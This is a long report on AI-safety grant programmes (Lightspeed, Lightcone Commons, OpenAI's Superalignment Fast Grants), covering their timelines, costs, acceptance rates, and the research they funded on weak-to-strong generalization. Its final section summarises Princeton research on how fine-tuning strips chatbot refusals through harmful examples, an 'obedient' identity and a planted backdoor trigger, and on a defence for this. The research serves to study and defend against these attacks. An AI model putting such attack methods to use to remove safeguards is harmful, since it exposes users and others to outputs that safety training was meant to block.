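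The larger total came from additional funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists each Lightspeed grant in two tranches. The first adds up to $5.67 million, close to the planned budget, and the second to $3.95 million. Of the 95 recipients, 27 appear only in the second. Habryka recalled that the extra money arrived after Lightcone had announced its decisions, and that some rejections were then reversed.

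Recipients may have received less than $9.62 million. *Lightcone Infrastructure*, the non-profit's fundraising page on Manifund, gives the total Lightspeed distributed as about $8 million. Earlier speculation grants from SFF or a sister organisation replaced about $450,000 of the recommended money, which explains only part of the difference.

Judging mostly by project names, about two-thirds of the money clearly went to AI safety, or up to nine-tenths counting mixed and unclear cases. Alignment research received less, because "AI safety" here includes $404,200 for litigation and $88,900 for a movement to halt the development of advanced AI. The two largest grants went to research organisations, Orthogonal ($493,000) and FAR AI ($472,577). Other recipients included several teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a biosecurity company and a study of vegan nutrition.

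Lightcone came close to meeting its deadlines. Decisions were due by about 6 August. On 29 July, it told applicants still waiting that they would probably hear on 14 August and that the money would go out by the end of the month. It sent at least some decisions on 8 August, 33 days after the call had closed. That date is known because one email bounced, and the applicant heard nothing for months. Habryka recalls that the round finished on time or perhaps a week or two late.

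The record on urgent cases is less clear. Habryka said that everybody who asked for a quick answer got one within two weeks. Yet the email of 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, told the 200 or more applicants who had asked for both routes that the time for venture grants was over. Unless the email repeated an earlier refusal, some of them had waited more than two weeks.

Lightspeed had under $10 million to give away, far too little to fund all its good applications. Applicants asked for about $150 million in total. Habryka found $15–20 million of projects that met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and guessed that with more time he would have found another $5–10 million. By that estimate, he missed between a quarter and a third of the projects worth funding because he decided quickly. He would have had to refuse many of them anyway, so missing them matters only if they were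 better than the ones he funded, and only to that extent.

It is less clear how much of this money was new to the field. Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and the SFF round that ran alongside it. SFF used different evaluators and set its amounts after Lightspeed had chosen its grants, to avoid funding the same work twice. SFF had expected to distribute $9–21 million and recommended $9.16 million, or $18.78 million including Lightspeed's grants. These totals are consistent with Tallinn having moved part of his giving from SFF to Lightspeed. If so, applicants got a second chance and an earlier answer but little extra money.

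### Was it fast?

Hepburn liked Lightspeed and wanted to see it again, but he had two objections. He thought it unwise to name a programme after speed, which every other funder was failing at, because the name created expectations that were hard to meet. One of Habryka's colleagues had made a similar point at the launch, suggesting "Quite Fast Grants" because lightspeed ought to mean about 24 hours. Hepburn also found the S-process a strange choice for a programme meant to be fast. As far as he knew, nobody had ever run it quickly, and because it cannot start until every input is in place, a small delay to one of them can hold up the whole process.

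Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both Lightspeed and the S-process. Both included speculation grants, which he called by far the fastest way he knew to make grants. SFF had been using them for years.

They were talking about different groups of applicants. Habryka was right about people who attracted a grantor's interest. For others, Lightspeed's ordinary route took between 33 days, if they applied at the last minute, and about two months, if they applied on the first day. The LTFF had recently been no slower, with a median of 29 days. Lightspeed showed that an S-process round can finish about a month after its deadline, and Hepburn himself called its decisions pretty quick overall, but its team was trying hard to be fast. SFF's own round happens once a year, and in the conversation with Chen even Habryka described it as very slow and very heavy.

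Lightspeed did better at giving people a date. Hepburn said he judged funders mainly by how late they were, because uncertainty hurts applicants, and he thought Lightspeed had managed this well even though its decisions took longer than he expected. This standard seems right for most people in the field. A researcher who knows that she will hear in the first week of August can ask a landlord or an employer to wait until then. If she knows only that the median wait is 29 days, she can't name a date, because half of all applicants wait longer and she doesn't know how much longer.

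### The cost of a fast round

Lightspeed paid its five evaluators $20,000 each. Running it took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, a good part of which was Habryka's. He estimated that Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to keep holding such rounds. For one round a year of the same size, that is

$500,000 ÷ $9.62 million ≈ 5%

of the money moved, compared with an overhead of under 3% for the COVID programme, which could rely on staff and software that already existed.

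Habryka's $500,000 estimate includes the value of staff time beyond salaries. If $100,000 of it was for evaluators, the other $400,000 covers eight months of staff time at $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. He estimated that his own time was worth about $700,000 a year to Lightcone, though he drew no salary. If ordinary staff earned, say, $150,000 a year, the same eight months would cost $100,000, and the whole round would cost about 2% of the money it distributed. But Lightspeed relied heavily on one experienced person who had other work to run, and a cheaper team might not have finished on time.

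Lightcone could not raise even this much for operations, although donors were willing to give nearly $10 million to the projects themselves. Habryka named operations funding as one of the big obstacles to a second round, and said that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, had told Lightcone it would fund only LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) broadly supports his account. It records $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a final "exit grant" of $370,000 for everything else. The lawsuit from FTX's estate also made it awkward for Lightcone to hold donors' money.

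### The successor in 2026

In July 2026 Lightcone revived Lightspeed's method under a new name, Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders use the S-process together. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million and planned another every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, was to give about $5 million, and the LTFF about $2 million. The LTFF also shares its recent applications with the platform. By November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants had been decided.

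To cover its costs, the new platform charges funders 5% on top of their grants, with 3% for Lightcone and 2% for the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. On $20 million, that comes to $600,000 for Lightcone and $400,000 for the evaluators in a single round, which is more than Habryka had thought he needed for a year. Unlike Lightspeed's flat fee, a percentage gives evaluators a reason to encourage funders to spend more.

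Applying has become even quicker, but decisions now take longer. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says the form, which has four required parts, takes "a few minutes", though a careful applicant will surely spend longer. The first call closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October, so even last-minute applicants had to wait two months, about twice as long as at Lightspeed. Anyone who applied a day late had to wait five months, until about 23 January. Habryka told Chen that he would eventually like to settle grants every month.

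SFF's experience suggests why he has not started there. In its 2026 round, each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on the more than 200 applications left after a first filter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). SFF expects every evaluator to look at every application, which leaves at most nine minutes for each, not much more than the COVID reviewers had. Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator four times, spent well over the allotted time and still thought the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they know little about, which should help more than asking them to read faster.

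The platform again relies on individuals with their own budgets, now called direct grantors, for urgent cases. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project is also selected in the next round, the first $10,000 of that round's award goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors can therefore keep making grants indefinitely if their projects are later selected, but otherwise they run out of money unless a funder replenishes their budget.

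The reliability of such a route depends on the organisation that runs it. In 2026 SFF stopped all speculation grants to advocacy groups partway through a round, when about 25 organisations already expected the money. Habryka estimated the delayed grants at $3 million to $10 million, and said the decision finally pushed him to build his own platform.

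## What did the Superalignment Fast Grants offer, and who applied?

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023, four months after Lightspeed sent out its first decisions. The $10 million budget was similar to Lightspeed's, but OpenAI, as the maker of ChatGPT, could reach researchers who had never heard of Lightcone. Part of the money came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The newsletter Smol AI reported that Jan Leike, a leader of the superalignment team, was launching the grants and that Patrick Collison's COVID-era programme had inspired them. Leike's colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, on his website For Our Posterity, that he was excited to have made it happen.

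### The terms

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, and offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Project grants ran for one or two years, according to a listing by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS).

These were large sums for the field. Even the smallest project grant was nearly twice Lightspeed's median of about $55,000. A researcher who needed $20,000 to finish one experiment could apply only by proposing a project five times as large.

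Half of the fellowship was a stipend, and half covered research costs, including computing time. OpenAI said in its FAQ that it hoped to pay the research half directly to students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. Direct payment would also bypass the university's contract office. Students who needed more computing time could apply for an ordinary grant instead. OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship beyond the first year if it went well.

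Recipients had few obligations. They had to send a brief progress email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI also planned to invite them to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and to hold office hours where they could discuss their work.

Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI was looking for people who wanted to try it for the first time. Its reviewers would often have to judge whether applicants they didn't know could do the work. The COVID-era programme, by contrast, had accepted only established group leaders.

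They would also have little information to judge by. OpenAI advised applicants to keep the main application short and to explain their background, their concrete plan and why it mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Applicants could attach or link to longer documents. This makes sense for someone with a finished paper, but in a competitive round it may also tempt people to attach a long proposal to the short one.

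### What OpenAI wanted to fund

OpenAI named three main research directions: weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. Under interpretability, it asked whether researchers could use their understanding of a model's internals to build a lie detector for AI. It also listed several smaller topics:

- honesty;
- chain-of-thought faithfulness, or whether the reasoning that a model writes out is the reasoning that actually led to its answer;
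- adversarial robustness, or whether a model still behaves well when someone designs inputs to make it fail;
- evaluations and testbeds, meaning tests of what models do and artificial settings in which to try out alignment methods.

OpenAI welcomed other topics too, but its page for applicants described alignment as "a solvable machine learning problem", which suggests that it mainly hoped for experiments on existing models. A philosopher or an economist could apply, but would have had to work out how their research fitted the programme.

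Weak-to-strong generalization, the team's newest line of work, came first on the list. Collin Burns, one of its researchers, had previewed the results on 9 December, five days before the announcement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023) describes an experiment in which the team trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, on the correct answers to a language task. It reached a little over 60% accuracy. They then trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, mistakes included. GPT-4 did significantly better than the small model, though not as well as when the team trained it on the correct answers. Across 22 such tasks, strong models usually outperformed the weak models whose answers they were trained on.

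The team improved on this with a small change to the training, rewarding the strong model for confident predictions. This made it easier for the model to give a different answer when a label looked wrong, and it helped on about three-quarters of the tasks. With very weak teachers and very strong students, accuracy rose from about 60% to over 80%. The results were weaker for the reward models used in ordinary alignment training, a case Burns thought arguably mattered more.

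He also pointed out one way the experiment might be too optimistic. Nobody trains today's large models to predict what small models will say, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their errors. A student that can imitate its teacher perfectly may learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

Burns used the talk to recruit. He said the experiments needed little computing power and were closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment research he knew of. People could contribute without a background in alignment, and he thought the main shortage was of researchers, not ideas. If he was right, it made sense to open the grants to newcomers, at least for this direction. He said less about whether newcomers could do as well in the other directions.

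### The prizes that became grants

Burns promised his audience $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the following year. The prizes never went ahead, and according to a note above the transcript, the money went into the Superalignment Fast Grants instead. That money accounts for most of the rise from $7 million to $10 million.

The change affected who could take part. A prize rewards finished work, so the funder can judge results rather than predict them from a stranger's short application. But researchers have to pay for the work themselves and may get nothing back. A professor with a salary and a computing cluster can take that risk more easily than a student.

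Dropping the prizes also affected the choice of topics. The prizes would have reserved more than a fifth of the original $9 million or so for work on a single paper, whereas researchers working in any direction could compete for the grants. OpenAI gave no public reason for the change. Grants better suited its wish to attract newcomers, but the whole $10 million would now depend on how well reviewers could judge proposals in a few weeks.

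### Ninety-four days

Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised to get back to applicants within four weeks of that date, or by 17 March. The time from the announcement to the promised answer was therefore

66 days to apply + 28 days to decide = 94 days

Someone who applied on the last day should have heard back within 28 days, and someone who applied on the first day within 94. The 28-day wait is about the same as the Long-Term Future Fund's median of 29 days, and a little shorter than the 33 days that Lightspeed's last-minute applicants waited. It is much longer than the 48 hours that the COVID-era founders first promised, or the 14 days they allowed themselves for their second call, but far shorter than the 8 to 20 months an NIH grant takes.

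The 66 days before the deadline gave newcomers time to hear about the call, read up on the subject and find collaborators. Many of them would have missed a two-week window over Christmas. But early applicants had to wait for everyone else, and gained nothing by being early. OpenAI could have answered applications as they came in, as the COVID-era programme did, though reviewers would then have had to choose the first projects without knowing how good the later ones would be.

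The short application form was most useful to people who heard about the grants late. On Friday 16 February, Jobst Heitzig, who leads a game theory group at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, sent the call to a mailing list on social choice, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. He warned that only two days were left but said the form was short (Heitzig, 2024, *Short-notice funding opportunity, deadline Sunday*). Less than eight hours later, William Zwicker, an emeritus professor of mathematics, replied that he might join if the group applied. The exchange does not show whether they did. An NIH proposal takes three months or more to write, so two days' notice would have been too short for one.

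Universities could shorten the time researchers had to apply. UTS required its researchers to apply through a central grants office and set its internal deadline at 9 February, nine days before OpenAI's. They therefore could not make the last-minute application that Heitzig suggested.

There is little evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise to "get back to you" within four weeks, which could mean a decision, an interview or a request for more detail. The few dated public records come from winners' universities. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) appeared on 13 November 2024, almost eight months after OpenAI's response was due, and describes the research as still to come. The University of Virginia also announced its award before the work had begun.

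Neither announcement gives the date when the researchers learned of the award or received the money. Oxford may have known since March and waited to publicise the grant until the doctoral student whose research it supports was ready to start. But if the contract did take until November, payment took more than twice as long as the application period and the promised review combined. OpenAI set a deadline for answering applicants but not for paying them, so a slow payment would not have broken any promise.

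In April 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a pilot programme for outside researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, with answers due by 25 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Applicants had 27 days to apply, less than half as long as for the Fast Grants, and could wait up to 83 days for an answer, almost three times as long.

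### 2,700 applications for 50 awards

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, an acceptance rate of 1.9%, according to the University of Virginia, where the computer scientist Yu Meng received $200,000. The University of Oxford puts the rate "below 2%". Both universities probably got their numbers from OpenAI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

If OpenAI spent the full $10 million on those 50 awards, they averaged $200,000, the amount Meng received. At most two projects could have received the advertised maximum of $2 million. Three such awards would have cost $6 million, leaving $4 million for the other 47 projects, which required at least $4.7 million at the $100,000 minimum.

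For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund received 825 applications over 11 months that included the whole of OpenAI's call (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). OpenAI received more than three times as many in nine and a half weeks.

| Programme | Applications | Awards | Acceptance rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-era Fast Grants, 2020 | About 6,000 | 260 | 4% | $190,000 |
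| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | About 600 | 95 | 16% | $101,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% | $40,000 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2024 | 2,700 | 50 | 1.9% | $200,000, if OpenAI spent the full sum |

OpenAI's acceptance rate was lower partly because of the programme's design. OpenAI offered large grants, required no experience, kept the form simple and had one of the best-known names in technology, all of which attract applicants without adding to the budget. To match the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate on the same budget, OpenAI would have had to make about 520 awards of $19,000 each, less than a fifth of its minimum grant.

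OpenAI's low acceptance rate may partly reflect weak applications, so it does not prove that OpenAI turned away hundreds of good projects. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected 153 of its 825 applications at first glance, and OpenAI's call, which was open to complete beginners, may well have drawn a higher proportion of hopeless ones. If half of its applications were hopeless, OpenAI funded 3.7% of the rest, which is still lower than any other rate in the table. It almost certainly rejected some worthwhile projects, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

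The low success rate also undid much of the benefit of the short form. If each application took two hours, the 2,700 applicants spent 5,400 hours in total, or 108 hours per award, compared with 12 to 23 hours in the COVID-era programme and 6 to 13 at Lightspeed. A long form would have been far worse. British lead applicants, who spend a median of 175 hours on an application and succeed 23% of the time, spend about 760 hours per award.

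With $10 million for 2,700 applications, each application was worth about $3,700 in research money on average, a good return on two hours of work. If applying had taken the 116 hours that lead investigators spend on a US federal proposal, the return would have been about $32 an hour, and few established scientists would have applied.

### What is known about the applicants

OpenAI never published a breakdown of the 2,700 applications by field, country or career stage. It also did not say how many came from students seeking the fellowship, or how many applicants were new to alignment, although attracting newcomers was one of the programme's main aims.

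The call for applications circulated widely. Northwestern University listed it for researchers at its School of Communication, and the University of Nairobi shared it in a notice titled *Superalignment Fast Grants*. On OpenAI's user forum, someone who opened a topic titled *Russian person trying to get grant* was told that OpenAI's staff did not monitor the forum and that applicants should use email. These examples show who could have heard about the grants, but little about who applied, because a university office may forward every funding notice it receives.

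People already working on AI safety also had good reason to apply. *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a forum post from the week of the announcement, urged organisations and independent researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to apply. It argued that the movement might run short of funds as it grew and needed outside donors. Many of the projects Lightspeed had turned down that summer were very likely still looking for money in December, so some of OpenAI's 2,700 applications may have been proposals that other funders had already seen.

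About 2,650 applicants were rejected, but there are few public accounts from them. This could be a good sign, since people have less to complain about after a two-hour application than after a three-month one. It also leaves unclear whether they heard back by 17 March and whether OpenAI gave them any reasons. Tracing the applicants who narrowly missed out would help show what difference the grants made, as it would for the COVID-era programme.

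A funder can easily release this information. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, it reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. It also described what it looked for at the first stage and who assessed the full proposals. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to that round and, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, had no influence on how the institute chose projects.

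### Who read the applications?

OpenAI did not name its reviewers either. Its announcement credits 18 people, including Leike, Burns, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but only for contributing to the announcement. Some of them may have reviewed applications, and so may people who are not listed.

The numbers do limit what kind of review was possible. If all 18 had given ten hours a week to the task for four weeks, they would have had

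18 people × 40 hours = 720 hours

720 hours ÷ 2,700 applications = 16 minutes per application

That is two to four times what the COVID-era reviewers had, but it has to cover every reading of the application and any discussion. Reviewers for the British research councils spend a median of five hours on each application. If three reviewers had spent that long on each of OpenAI's, they would have needed 40,500 hours, equivalent to about 250 people working full-time for the four weeks. OpenAI therefore either rejected most applications after a quick look or took longer than it had promised.

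A quick review can work well if the bad applications are obvious. It is riskier when the funder has invited newcomers, who may lack a well-known laboratory or supervisor to reassure a hurried reviewer. OpenAI advised applicants to be concrete and concise, which gave unknown applicants some chance to stand out but also favoured people who were good at writing short proposals. OpenAI published neither its criteria nor the backgrounds of those it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how much reputation counted.

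### The argument over one more question

One user of an online forum proposed that OpenAI add a question to the application form, and suggested that other alignment funders, such as Open Philanthropy, consider it too. A reader replied that this was how a fast grants programme turns into an NIH process. The reader argued that questions should help the funder find the best applicants as quickly as possible, not push everybody to think harder about an issue that one person believes the field neglects. The reader also thought that using questions this way was a much greater burden than the proposer assumed.

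If the application had one more question that took fifteen minutes to answer, 2,700 applicants would spend 675 hours on it, or 13.5 hours for each of the 50 awards. About 98% of those hours would come from people who don't get a grant. One such question would do little harm, but people who care about other neglected issues could ask for their own, and ten questions would add 135 hours per award.

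Still, an extra question can be worth asking if the answers change which projects win. A question that exposes dangerous or badly planned projects through two-sentence answers may save reviewers more time than they spend reading those answers. A question meant only to make applicants reflect is harder to justify on a first form, since almost none of them will carry out the project.

Both sides could have had most of what they wanted if OpenAI had put the question only to shortlisted applicants. With 100 finalists, fifteen minutes each would take 25 hours in total, and the people thinking about the neglected issue would be those likely to do the research. This would add a second step to the review, which might lengthen a four-week decision by a week or two.

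## Who received Superalignment grants, and what did their research produce?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of its 50 Superalignment awards. University announcements and acknowledgements in research papers identify six of them, or seven if two Princeton researchers who credit OpenAI in the same paper held separate grants. That is about one award in eight, enough to examine some of the research but too few to judge the programme by its average result.

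### The awards that can be identified

Four of the six grants are known from announcements. The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's *Research Highlight* reports that Zhiyuan Li, a professor there, and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton won a joint grant in April 2024. The University of Virginia announced Yu Meng's grant, and the University of Oxford announced one to Philip Torr's group for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What do we want AI to optimize for?* (2024) reports a grant to Silviu Pitis, who was in the last year of a computer science doctorate at Toronto.

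The other two appear only in the acknowledgements of papers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges a Superalignment Fast Grant for supporting Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) acknowledges "an OpenAI SuperAlignment Grant", almost certainly from the same programme.

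| Recipients | Institution | Subject | Earliest date on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora | TTIC and Princeton | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | April 2024 |
| Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda | Princeton | Safety training that is harder to undo | June 2024 |
| Yu Meng | Virginia | Learning from imperfect and changing supervision | September 2024 |
| Silviu Pitis | Toronto | Design of rewards for AI systems | October 2024 |
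| Philip Torr's group | Oxford | Interpretability | November 2024 |
| Baharan Mirzasoleiman's group | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | February 2025 |

The April date is the best evidence on whether OpenAI answered applicants on time. OpenAI had promised to reply by 17 March, so if Li and Arora first heard in April, the reply was two to six weeks late. OpenAI may have contacted them earlier with questions.

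All six awards went to people at universities, although nonprofits and independent researchers could also apply. This is probably because awards to universities are easier to find. Universities have press offices, and their researchers write papers with formal acknowledgements, whereas an independent researcher may mention a grant only on a personal page. Even if 15 of the 50 awards had gone to people outside universities, a random sample of six would include none of them about one time in ten.

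Searching for papers on alignment topics that acknowledge OpenAI funding can also turn up work that the Superalignment grants didn't fund. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) is about weak-to-strong generalization and credits an OpenAI grant, but the grant came from a different programme, for research on agentic AI systems.

Three of the six identified awards concern weak-to-strong generalization or something close to it, and none is clearly about scalable oversight, although OpenAI named both as main directions. With so few awards, this could be chance. It could also be that applicants followed the order of OpenAI's list, which put its own team's newest research first.

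### How much of the gap does the student recover?

Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI scored their weak-to-strong experiments with a measure called performance gap recovered. It compares the strong model (the student) with the weak one it learns from (the teacher) and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the same strong model reaches when researchers train it on the correct answers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

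Suppose the teacher gets 60% of film reviews right, the student gets 80%, and the student's ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the teacher and that ceiling, for a score of 67%. The score is 0% if the student only matches the teacher, negative if it does worse, and 100% if it reaches its ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

The same percentage can reflect different losses in accuracy. A teacher at 87%, a student at 89% and a ceiling of 90% also give 67%, but here the bad labels lower the student's accuracy by one point, compared with ten in the first case. The measure also becomes unstable when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If they are two points apart, one point of random variation in the student's accuracy moves the score by 50 percentage points.

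A high score doesn't prove that the student learned much from its teacher, either. At the talk where Burns previewed the work, an audience member asked whether the strong model would do just as well if it ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that simply asking the model for the answer was competitive for the largest models, such as GPT-4, but clearly worse for smaller ones. So for the models that most resemble future systems, the student may have been able to recover part of the gap without the weak labels.

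Another, more fundamental question from the audience was how anyone would tell that a system had generalized as intended without having the correct answers. Researchers need those answers to calculate the score, because they use them both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test, but nobody will have them when people supervise a system that knows more than they do. Burns said he strongly suspected that researchers could still estimate whether the system had generalized as intended, for instance by checking whether very different ways of generalizing would fit the training labels equally well, but he left this mostly to future work. The UCLA group later used OpenAI's money to work on a version of this problem.

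### Predicting success without the answers

Xue and her colleagues asked which of a teacher's mistakes the student will repeat. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed function that turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. For a film review, some of these numbers might reflect praise, others length or sarcasm. Training the model for a task then only sets how much each number counts toward the answer.

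Their main result is that the student repeats the teacher's mistakes when they involve a pattern that the student's main representations capture and the teacher's miss. For example, a small teacher that cannot detect sarcasm will label sarcastic reviews as positive. A large student that can detect it may learn from these labels that sarcasm means approval, and mislabel new sarcastic reviews too. But if the teacher's errors follow no pattern that the student represents strongly, the student may memorise the wrong labels without making similar errors on new reviews.

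To express this mathematically, Xue and colleagues define the prediction gap as the average squared difference between what the student predicts and what it would have predicted after training on correct answers. They show that, apart from a small remainder,

prediction gap ≤ C × ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖²

C is the average squared size of the correct labels and is fixed for a given dataset. P_w keeps the part of any pattern of labels that the weak teacher's main representations can express, and I − P_w keeps the rest. P_s then keeps the part of that remainder that the strong student can express. The double bars measure how large this last part can be in the worst case. Researchers can calculate that worst-case value from the two models' representations of the inputs, without any correct labels.

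A simplified case in the paper shows how the student can outdo its teacher. The teacher sees the correct answer mixed with irrelevant noise. Suppose the answer makes up 70% of this signal and the noise 30%. Xue's formulas then give the following average squared errors:

1. The teacher's error is 0.30. Of this, 0.09 comes from understating the correct answer and 0.21 from the noise.
2. The student's main representation contains the correct answer, so it can express the understatement, and copies it.
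3. It cannot express the noise in the same way, so that part disappears when the student meets new examples.
4. The student's error is therefore 0.09. With a ceiling of almost no error, it has recovered (0.30 − 0.09) ÷ 0.30 = 70% of the gap, measured in errors instead of accuracy.

The student can fit the noise in its training examples without reproducing it on other examples, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Some earlier theories explained weak-to-strong generalization by the student's failure to fit the wrong labels, so they could not cover this case. This case matters in practice because large models can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

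The group then ran three experiments on real models. In each, they used the same student with different teachers and checked whether the student's error was larger when the overlap was larger.

| Tasks | Student | Teachers | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three properties of molecules, such as solubility | MolBERT | 150 small models | Final layer |
| Moral judgements (two datasets) | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other language models | Final layer |
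| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

The ranking by overlap closely matched the ranking by error in all three experiments. The teacher's size was a worse predictor. Among the molecular models, some small ones made better teachers than models twice their size, probably because they had trained for longer. In the third experiment, size correlated poorly with the student's error once the largest teachers were left out, while overlap still predicted it well.

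The third experiment is the most important because it trains a whole language model, while the theory strictly covers only the training of a final layer. Training the whole model changes its representation, so Xue and her colleagues used the activity throughout the original model as a substitute, after finding that the last layer alone worked less well. They present this as a proof of concept. The calculation also requires choosing two settings, and a user without correct answers could not check which values work best.

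A laboratory could use this method to choose among several teachers, but not to certify the student, because a good ranking does not show how large the remaining error is. A more basic problem is that the method needs the teacher's internal representations. In the situation that worries OpenAI, the teacher is a person, and nobody can calculate P_w for a person. A model trained to imitate the human supervisor might serve instead, but the result would then depend on how well the model reproduces the supervisor's blind spots.

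The formula also offers some support for a worry Burns raised in his talk, that future models will be good at imitating people's errors. If the student can represent everything, P_s removes nothing, and the student can copy every mistake the teacher makes. A more capable student can potentially perform better, but it may also be able to copy more of its teacher's mistakes.

### A similar result with other money

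Much of the UCLA group's starting point came from research that OpenAI's programme did not fund. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple inequality for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

All three are average squared differences. In the example above, the teacher's error was 0.30 and the student disagreed with it by 0.21, so the student's error could be at most 0.09, and it was exactly 0.09. The student's error must be lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. This holds only if the student has a representation good enough for the task and is free to choose any blend of two answers that it could give separately.

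Charikar and colleagues also used the inequality to choose among students. They trained one student with each of eight teachers to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, then picked the student for which the teacher's error minus the disagreement was smallest. That student had the lowest error of the eight, at 1.07, against 1.12 to 1.24 for the others.

To do this, however, they had to know the teacher's error, which requires having the correct answers. The UCLA method does not need correct answers, and it also explains what the teacher contributes, which the earlier theory left out. These are real advances, but they build closely on the earlier paper, and the UCLA molecular experiment follows that paper's set-up.

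Charikar and his colleagues posted their paper in May 2024, a month after OpenAI made its awards. They acknowledge support from Simons Investigator Awards held by Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant. Other teams built on their work. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extended the inequality from numbers to categories, such as positive and negative reviews.

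*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites at least 16 papers on the subject. Some address problems that the UCLA theory leaves open, such as what happens when the student model is given different kinds of data after training, or when the training data contain misleading correlations. The theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, but people who supervise a new and more capable system cannot count on that.

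### Safety that lasts longer than five words

The Princeton paper deals with adversarial robustness, one of the smaller topics in OpenAI's call. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but many also let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can remove the refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it. The new paper is about why the safety training is so easy to undo.

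Qi and colleagues argue that this training takes a shortcut by mostly changing the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's reply. The model learns to open with something like "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows. If an attacker gets the model to begin differently, it may go on to give a harmful answer much as it would have before the safety training.

They propose two remedies. One gives the model extra training examples so that its safe behaviour reaches further into the reply. The other protects the opening during fine-tuning, and it works by reducing the influence of any training example that would change the first five tokens too much. Each token in a training example normally pushes the model to make that token more likely. Under the new rule, the strength of the push is

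weight = 2 ÷ (1 + r^β)

where r is how many times more likely the token has become than in the original, safe model. At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The researchers set β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the weight is 48% if it comes first, 2% if it comes second to fifth, and 89% if it comes later. The model can therefore learn almost freely from the body of a customer's examples, while its opening words stay close to the original.

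Qi and his colleagues tried this on two chatbots with about seven billion parameters, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. The first of their three attacks trained the model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The second trained it to present itself as absolutely obedient. The third planted a hidden trigger, so that the model would behave safely unless the trigger appeared in the question. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary material, such as summaries of conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models then answered.

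| Fine-tuning | Llama, ordinary method | Llama, protected opening | Gemma, ordinary method | Gemma, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Hidden trigger, when present | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

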